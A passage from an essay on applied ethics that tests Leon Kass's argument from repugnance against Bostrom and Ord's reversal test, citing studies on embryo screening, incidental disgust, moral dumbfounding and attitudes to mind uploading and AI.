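Because people can keep disagreeing about such costs and risks, Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test. In their example, a chemical gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage in everyone. Nobody can remove it, but scientists develop a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. It seems clear that people should take it. Many years later the chemical is about to disappear, and everyone will gradually become more intelligent than people were before the accident. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should then poison the water again to stay as they are.

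Almost everyone would say no. But if it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, the same rise should be good in a society whose water was never poisoned. The refusal to poison the water is an overall judgment, so it already takes account of transition costs, risk and the interests of existing people.

The two situations are not quite the same, because by the time the poison disappears, the whole population has lived with the gene therapy for years and any hidden side effects have had time to appear. Bostrom and Ord avoid this problem by assuming that the therapy is safe, which no one could assume about a new treatment. They also acknowledge a possible moral difference between causing a rise in intelligence and allowing one. That difference would matter a great deal to Kass, who regards repugnance as a warning against "the excesses of human willfulness."

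### Longer lives and smarter embryos

The President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying the test to itself. In *Beyond Therapy*, a report with a foreword by Kass, it expressed many reservations about using medicine to extend healthy life. It then asked whether, if too long a life might lose some of its worth, people had already gone too far and should undo some of the past century's gains. The council said it would not favor this, but also denied that the present average lifespan was ideal. It noted that average life expectancy in the United States had risen by thirty years in a century while the maximum lifespan had hardly changed, and did not pursue the question further. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both a longer and a shorter maximum lifespan would be worse, it should argue for that view.

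The council can reply that its doubts were about "substantially longer lifespans." Someone can think ten more years would be good and two hundred would be bad without supposing that the present length is perfect. Bostrom and Ord say the test is less decisive for large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum. But if the council makes this defense, it should welcome a modest extension.

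Parents can now make a small choice of this kind. Companies can score embryos on many genes at once during in vitro fertilization, and at least two, Nucleus and Herasight, offer tests for intelligence, according to Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) reports a Herasight scientist's claim that customers could raise a child's IQ by up to 9 points, but notes serious scientific doubts about how well genes predict such traits. He objects that these companies pressure parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

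One version of this worry is that if every child gained nine points, no child would be ahead of the others and the effort would be wasted. This version fails the reversal test, because if intelligence were useful only for beating other people, a chemical that took nine points from every child would do no harm, which hardly anyone believes. But an opponent of screening can object to the competitive pressure itself. That objection passes the test, because the opponent can consistently say that parents would be better off with less pressure, and can point to Fechtel's example of New York preschools that immerse toddlers in Mandarin. Screening changes both intelligence and competitive pressure, so the result depends on which one people choose to test.

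A study in *Nature Human Behaviour* comes close to putting half of the test to the public. Asked in the abstract, people preferred screening for disease to screening for traits like intelligence. But *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports that when 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. They evidently thought low intelligence was worth avoiding, but they might not pay to raise an average child's score if they dislike losses more than they value gains.

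### How far the test reaches Kass

The test covers the consequences of changing a continuous quantity, but a child is either a clone or not. The share of children born by cloning is continuous, but it is zero and cannot fall. A person who wants to keep it at zero is not claiming that it happens to have settled at the best of many possible values. Kass's case against cloning also rests partly on grounds other than consequences.

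The test does apply to Kass's fears about parental control. Parents already influence what their children will be like through their choice of partner, the timing of pregnancy, diet and upbringing. The test is whether someone who thinks more influence would be bad also thinks less would be good. Bostrom and Ord think that Sandel, a critic of enhancement who wants parents to be "open to the unbidden," would agree that less would be good, and so may pass. Kass may pass too, because he describes cloning as a giant step toward manufacturing children, "though not the first one," and regrets that people have become used to some of the earlier steps.

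Passing the reversal test would clear Kass only of bias toward the status quo. He prefers an older moral culture to the present one, and someone can be just as biased toward a remembered past, which the test cannot detect.

### A humanity without sex

Kass had considered a similar reversal in 1997. A friend asked him to suppose that human beings had always reproduced asexually and that someone had just invented sex, promising hardier offspring and much greater individuality. The friend asked whether Kass would then have to defend asexual reproduction because it was natural.

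Kass answers on biological grounds that such a humanity could not have existed. He says that asexual reproduction occurs only in the lowest forms of life, such as bacteria, fungi and some simple invertebrates. An asexual creature finds only things to eat or fear, whereas a sexual animal also looks for a mate, and Kass sees that search as the origin of love and social life. He also connects sex with death, because parents produce children who will replace them, while a creature that divides in two preserves itself.

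The biology is too simple, since some species of whiptail lizard consist entirely of females that reproduce without males, though they descend from sexual species. Even if human beings could never have evolved without sexual reproduction, it would not follow that every child must be produced that way. People who already fall in love and live in families would not stop doing so because a few of their neighbors were clones.

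Still, the answer helps Kass in one way, because his preference for sexual reproduction does not look like status quo bias. His reasons for valuing sex do not depend on its being the existing practice, and they imply that the asexual people should accept the invention. His preference would therefore stay the same if the status quo were reversed.

It does not help his argument from repugnance. The asexual people would probably find sex revolting, since each child would be an unpredictable mixture of two strangers, identical to neither. By Kass's rule, their widespread horror would be prima facie evidence that sex was a violation, and anyone who defended it would bear the burden of argument. Kass thinks sex is among the best things in human life, so he would have to say that their horror misled them. Replying that such people are impossible does not explain why horror should be more reliable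 in people who started from the opposite custom.

### When existing things deserve loyalty

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, denies that preferring the status quo is always irrational. He relies on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that people have reason to preserve existing valuable things even when they could replace them with something equally good or better. In the Bible, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten more children, who do not make up for the dead ones. Nebel suggests that either raising or lowering human intelligence might similarly damage existing ways of life that people have reason to keep. He says this only partly answers the reversal test, because the benefits of greater intelligence may outweigh the reason to keep those ways of life.

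The example of the poisoned water supply suggests that this reason is fairly weak. People who had lived with the poison for years would also have a way of life, but few would poison themselves again to preserve it. Cohen's principle also protects only valuable things, so someone still has to argue that a given custom is worth keeping.

Nebel's example explains one of the reactions Kass reports, the horror at conceiving a child as an exact replacement for one who has died. Parents love a particular child, and no copy can be that child. People can make this argument without mentioning disgust. But it shows only that the second child cannot replace the first, not that having the second is wrong, just as Job did nothing wrong by having more children.

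Janhonen suggests in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* that the emotional inclinations involved in status quo bias probably have some lasting adaptive value, and doubts that people should try to cancel them out. This is close to Kass's view of repugnance. Bostrom and Ord could counter with the example of the human taste for sugar, which helped our ancestors survive when food was scarce but now makes many people ill.

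Other critics question the test itself. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord should modify their description of it and clarify the burden of proof, that they overlook one way of meeting that burden, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose. The burden does need clarifying, because in one place they ask for an explanation of why no change would be an improvement, and in another only for "some good reason" to believe it. A cook who has tried more salt and less salt has good reason to think the amount is right, even if he can't explain why. Kass would welcome the weaker standard, since he believes that people can know more than they can say, but he lacks the cook's kind of evidence because nobody has lived among clones.

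Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, attacks both sides of the debate about transforming human beings. He complains that writers start by supposing that some remote technology became possible and soon treat it as something that demands a decision now. Some, for instance, start with the idea that people might one day conquer aging and end up claiming that anyone who questions the research is complicit in murder. He argues that ethical attention is scarce and that these imagined futures draw it away from technologies that are already changing people's lives.

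Bostrom and Ord assume a safe and affordable way to raise intelligence. They can reply to Nordmann that a thought experiment may reveal a bias even if the technology is never developed, and that an unlikely development may deserve preparation if the stakes are high enough. Embryo screening has also made part of their supposition real. Nordmann's complaint still applies to their assumption that the method works, because parents considering paying for a test today first need to know whether it predicts intelligence at all.

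## Experiments on disgust, and judgments about mind uploading and AI

Critics of Kass have also drawn on psychology. If a bad smell or a dirty room can make people condemn an act more harshly, disgust can distort their moral judgments without their noticing, and someone who recoils from cloning may be reacting partly to something else. Psychologists use the term "incidental disgust" for disgust whose source is unrelated to the act being judged. Early experiments suggested that it made moral judgments noticeably harsher, but later work has cast doubt on this.

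### Hypnosis and a filthy desk

In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotized volunteers and told them they would feel disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, such as "often". The volunteers then read short stories and judged the characters more harshly when the stories contained the word. In one story, a student who chose topics for discussion meetings had done nothing wrong, but some volunteers still condemned him.

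Simone Schnall and colleagues (2008) seated people at either a clean desk or a filthy one and had them judge the characters in short stories. McConnell and Kennett report that people at the filthy desk judged more harshly. The effect varied from person to person. According to *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox, 2016), Schnall's team found it in people especially sensitive to sensations inside their own bodies.

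The usual explanation is that people mistake the source of their feeling. *Scents of right and wrong* (2026), a paper on smells and moral judgment, describes how people sometimes treat an emotion they happen to feel as a reaction to what they are judging, especially if they have not noticed its cause. That would make it even harder for Kass to tell wise repugnance from mistaken repugnance.

### Later tests

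In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015), Landy and Goodwin pooled fifty published and unpublished studies. On average, disgust made moral judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. This means a random person from the disgusted group would be harsher than a random person from the comparison group about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Foul tastes and smells had the largest effect. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this publication bias, the average fell to practically zero (−0.01).

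Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues replied that Landy and Goodwin had confirmed most of their findings but drawn the wrong conclusions. They have a point if disgust affects only some people, such as those who are very aware of their bodies, because an average over everyone would then hide much of the effect.

Olatunji and his colleagues tried to induce stronger disgust by having 77 students keep a gloved hand in a tub of liquid while rating offenses such as lying to a good friend. Some tubs held imitation vomit, made of soup, black beans and fried gluten, which the students believed was real. For moderate offenses, these students gave an average rating of 3.62 on a scale from 0 to 7, not reliably different from the 3.42 given by students with a hand in lukewarm water. Students with a hand in ice water were the harshest, at 4.08. Discomfort apparently affected the ratings more than disgust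 did, although the ice water may also have been more intense. In a second experiment, students with a hand in the imitation vomit recommended harsher punishment for violations of purity than for other offenses. Disgust may therefore affect some kinds of moral judgment more than others, and judgments about human cloning could be among those affected.

In *Age and moral disgust* (2025), Corradi, Aguilar and colleagues showed 235 participants a disgusting, sad or neutral picture for 16 milliseconds before each of 24 stories about wrongdoing. The disgusting pictures did not make judgments harsher overall, and made them slightly milder when the wrongdoer was old. This is weak evidence against the early findings, because the researchers did not check whether pictures shown so briefly disgusted anyone. They also cite other studies that have cast doubt on the effect, including a 2020 project in which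 several laboratories repeated an experiment on disgusting tastes.

In the most recent pooled analysis, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025) conclude instead that inducing disgust does intensify moral judgments. The dispute is still open, and the findings of the hypnosis and filthy-desk experiments are not settled science.

If incidental disgust turns out to have no effect, Kass's critics lose an argument. It would be more likely that people horrified by cloning are reacting to cloning itself and not to an unrelated feeling. But they could still be reacting only to its strangeness. None of these experiments tested whether disgust at an act is a sign that the act is wrong. To test that, researchers would need to know independently which acts are wrong.

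### People who disgust easily

Other studies compare people who are easily disgusted with people who are not. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) pooled 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between sensitivity to disgust and harsh moral judgment. This correlation is much better established than the effect of incidental disgust, but it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in how harshly people judge. In an experiment by Corradi and his colleagues, the pictures made no overall difference, but participants who scored one point higher on a five-point disgust scale rated the wrongdoing about half a point less acceptable on a seven-point scale.

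Such a correlation does not show that disgust makes people harsh, because some people may react strongly to everything. Landy and Piazza (2019) found in *Re-evaluating moral disgust* that sensitivity to many kinds of feeling, not only disgust, predicted extreme judgments on many subjects. Some of what looks like moral disgust may also be a reaction to the risk of infection. In one of the studies in *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* (2015), people associated disgust mainly with signs of possible infection, even in good acts such as a nurse changing an old patient's soiled sheets. Once the researchers separated immorality from exposure to germs, its link with disgust largely disappeared.

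Moral judgments can also cause disgust. Salvo and his colleagues found that moral transgressions arouse disgust, with an average effect of about half a standard deviation. If someone feels disgust because they already believe an act is wrong, the disgust should not count as further evidence for that belief. Even disgust that feels immediate can come from a prior belief in this way.

Disgust also affects how people judge one another. In *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral*, Laurent and Li (2024) told 275 people about a man who snacked either on chips or on dead skin from his feet, and who then committed an offense such as shoplifting. Participants rated the skin-eater's character as more immoral, at 4.59 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.72, but they did not rate his offense as significantly worse or want a heavier punishment. In another experiment, a man with disgusting habits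 bought dinner for a penniless stranger, and participants thought him a little less moral than a man with merely odd habits who did the same. These results fit Nussbaum's complaint that disgust is directed at people rather than at what they do, though the finding on punishment makes them less worrying for the criminal law.

### Moral dumbfounding

Haidt studied people who, like many of those Kass defends, condemned an act without being able to say why. He gave them a story, "carefully written to be harmless," about a brother and sister who have loving, consensual, safe sex, and asked why it would be wrong. According to *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022), when participants said that a child might have deformities, the interviewer reminded them that the couple had used contraception. He dismissed their other reasons in the same way until they had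 none left, but many still held that the act was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that intuition, not reasoning, had produced their judgment.

Later psychologists questioned whether these people lacked reasons. Edward Royzman and two colleagues reported in 2015 that many readers did not believe the story's assurance that the siblings would escape harm. Their doubt is reasonable. Most people think a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone was still wrong to drive, and an interviewer repeating that nobody got hurt would not change their minds. The siblings also risked their relationship, and they could not have known beforehand that it would turn out well.

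People may also see harm where an outsider sees only a taboo. Gray and his colleagues describe interviews by the anthropologist Richard Shweder in which Brahmins in India condemned a son who ate chicken soon after his father's death. The Brahmins believed the meal would keep the father's soul from reaching the afterlife, though to an American this looked like a rule about food. They therefore had a reason for condemning the son, although it depends on a belief that others may reject.

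This gives Kass only limited help. If dumbfounded people have reasons they cannot put into words when questioned, he is right that their silence does not discredit their moral verdict. But the verdict is then only as good as those reasons, which no one can judge until someone states them. If dumbfounded people have no reasons, the experiment shows that a moral conviction can persist without any support, so its persistence would be poor evidence that it is true.

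McConnell and Kennett mention an experiment that gives more support for trusting unexplained feelings. People who thought carefully before choosing one of five artworks were more likely to regret their choice than people the experimenters had distracted. The researchers suggested that unconscious thought can take more information into account. But a person who hangs a picture on the wall soon finds out whether they like it, and nobody could check a feeling about cloning that way.

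### What a fall in opposition can show

Opposition to human cloning fell by about ten points in Gallup's polls up to 2015, although nobody had met a human clone. Some people may have got used to the idea, and younger people replaced older ones in the polls. Opposition would fall if the first horror had partly been a reaction to novelty, but also if Kass was right that people were forgetting how to shudder. To tell these explanations apart, a pollster would have to ask the same people repeatedly and find out why some of them changed their minds. But about four in five Americans still objected eighteen years after Dolly, so surprise alone probably doesn't explain their opposition.

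### Mind uploading

Researchers have also studied reactions to a more remote technology, mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) say that Kass openly appealed to his disgust when he condemned such technologies, and cite the journalist Mark O'Connell's book *To Be a Machine*. They wanted to know whether disgust also motivates ordinary people's objections.

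The 952 participants read about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines. The machines replace his brain cells one by one and copy each cell's function to a computer. His body then collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants answered questions such as whether he had acted immorally and whether the law should forbid what he did. They also filled in a questionnaire about how much they value purity, with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue." In the last two studies, the researchers also analyzed disgust, with separate scores for germs (stepping in dog feces), sex (hearing two strangers having sex) and moral offenses (shoplifting).

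The figures below show how much disapproval of the scientist rose, on a seven-point scale, for each additional point in a person's purity or sexual-disgust score, after the researchers controlled for some other traits.

| Participants | Purity | Sexual disgust |
|---|---|---|
| 268 Americans, online | 0.25 | – |
| 160 visitors to a Finnish library | 0.27 | – |
| 221 visitors to the same library | 0.27 | 0.20 |
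| 303 Finnish students, online | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Disgust at germs did not predict disapproval. Disapproval also did not depend on whether the scientist's mind ended up in a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. Disgust at needles cannot explain the results either, because in the last two studies the scientist swallowed the machines in a capsule.

Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, repeated the test on 1,007 English-speaking adults. Approval of uploading had a correlation of −0.32 with sexual disgust but only −0.08 with disgust at germs, and the link with sexual disgust remained after they controlled for political conservatism. Nobody has a good explanation for this link, and Dolan (2021), in *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, quotes Laakasuo as saying that his team "cannot make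 heads or tails" of it. The link with purity is also hard to interpret. Gray and his colleagues found that psychologists use "purity" in about nine senses, from respecting God to not eating gross things, so someone who scores high may be religious or traditional without being especially prone to disgust.

These correlations help predict who disapproves of uploading, but they do not show that it revolts people. When the 2018 team asked how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions were, average answers ranged from 2.7 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues analyzed further answers from the same 1,007 adults. Average approval was 4.58 out of 7 among people who did not believe in an afterlife and 3.91 among those who did, both close to the midpoint of 4. Kass's argument depends on widespread revulsion, and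 these volunteers reported little. A short story may, however, provoke less horror than real uploading would.

Those who disapproved may also have had a reason. In the story, the scientist wakes up in the computer, but a reader may think that he died and that the computer now runs a copy of him. The 2018 paper rejects this explanation because people who condemned suicide were more favorable to uploading. But it also says that higher scores on its suicide scale mean greater acceptance of suicide. If that description is correct, people who condemned suicide were actually less favorable to uploading, and some participants may well have thought that the scientist was killing himself.

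Fans of science fiction were consistently more favorable to uploading. Familiarity may have made the idea less disturbing, or people who already liked such ideas may have sought out the books and films. The 2021 study also found slightly higher approval among manipulative, self-interested people, but the correlation was only 0.18, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in approval. A follower of Kass might see this as a sign that shallow souls do not shudder, though a technology can be harmless even if people with these traits like it.

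The link between concern for purity and disapproval may not extend to other ways of altering the mind. *Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities?* (2023) examined attitudes to the kind of enhancement that Bostrom and Ord discuss and found that concern for purity did not help predict them once the researchers accounted for other traits.

### Artificial intelligence

In a 2025 survey, Simon Friis and James Riley asked Americans which occupations AI should be allowed to take over. Many objections faded when people imagined an AI that did the work better and more cheaply. But people still found it morally repugnant for AI to take over a small share of occupations, including therapy and spiritual leadership. Their objections to AI in these occupations were therefore not only about poor performance, but the survey does not show whether they were justified.

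In *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?*, the bioethicist Larry Churchill (2026) asks what an AI would need in order to be ethical. He argues that ethics takes emotion, imagination, memory and habit as well as reasoning, and that a machine could be excellent at logic yet fail to notice that it faced an ethical issue. Churchill does not discuss repugnance, but his argument resembles Kass's weaker claim that a feeling can alert people to something their reasoning has missed.

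Developers therefore have to decide what an AI should do with human reactions that nobody can justify. If it copies them, it will copy prejudices too, such as the old disgust at mixed-race couples. If it accepts only the reactions that meet a stated criterion, developers need the criterion that Nussbaum could not find in Kass. In its published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic chooses a third course and asks Claude to take moral intuitions seriously as data even when they resist systematic justification. That is close to treating repugnance as prima facie evidence. But a language model learns from what people have written, so the fact that it shares a common human reaction is not independent evidence that the reaction is right.
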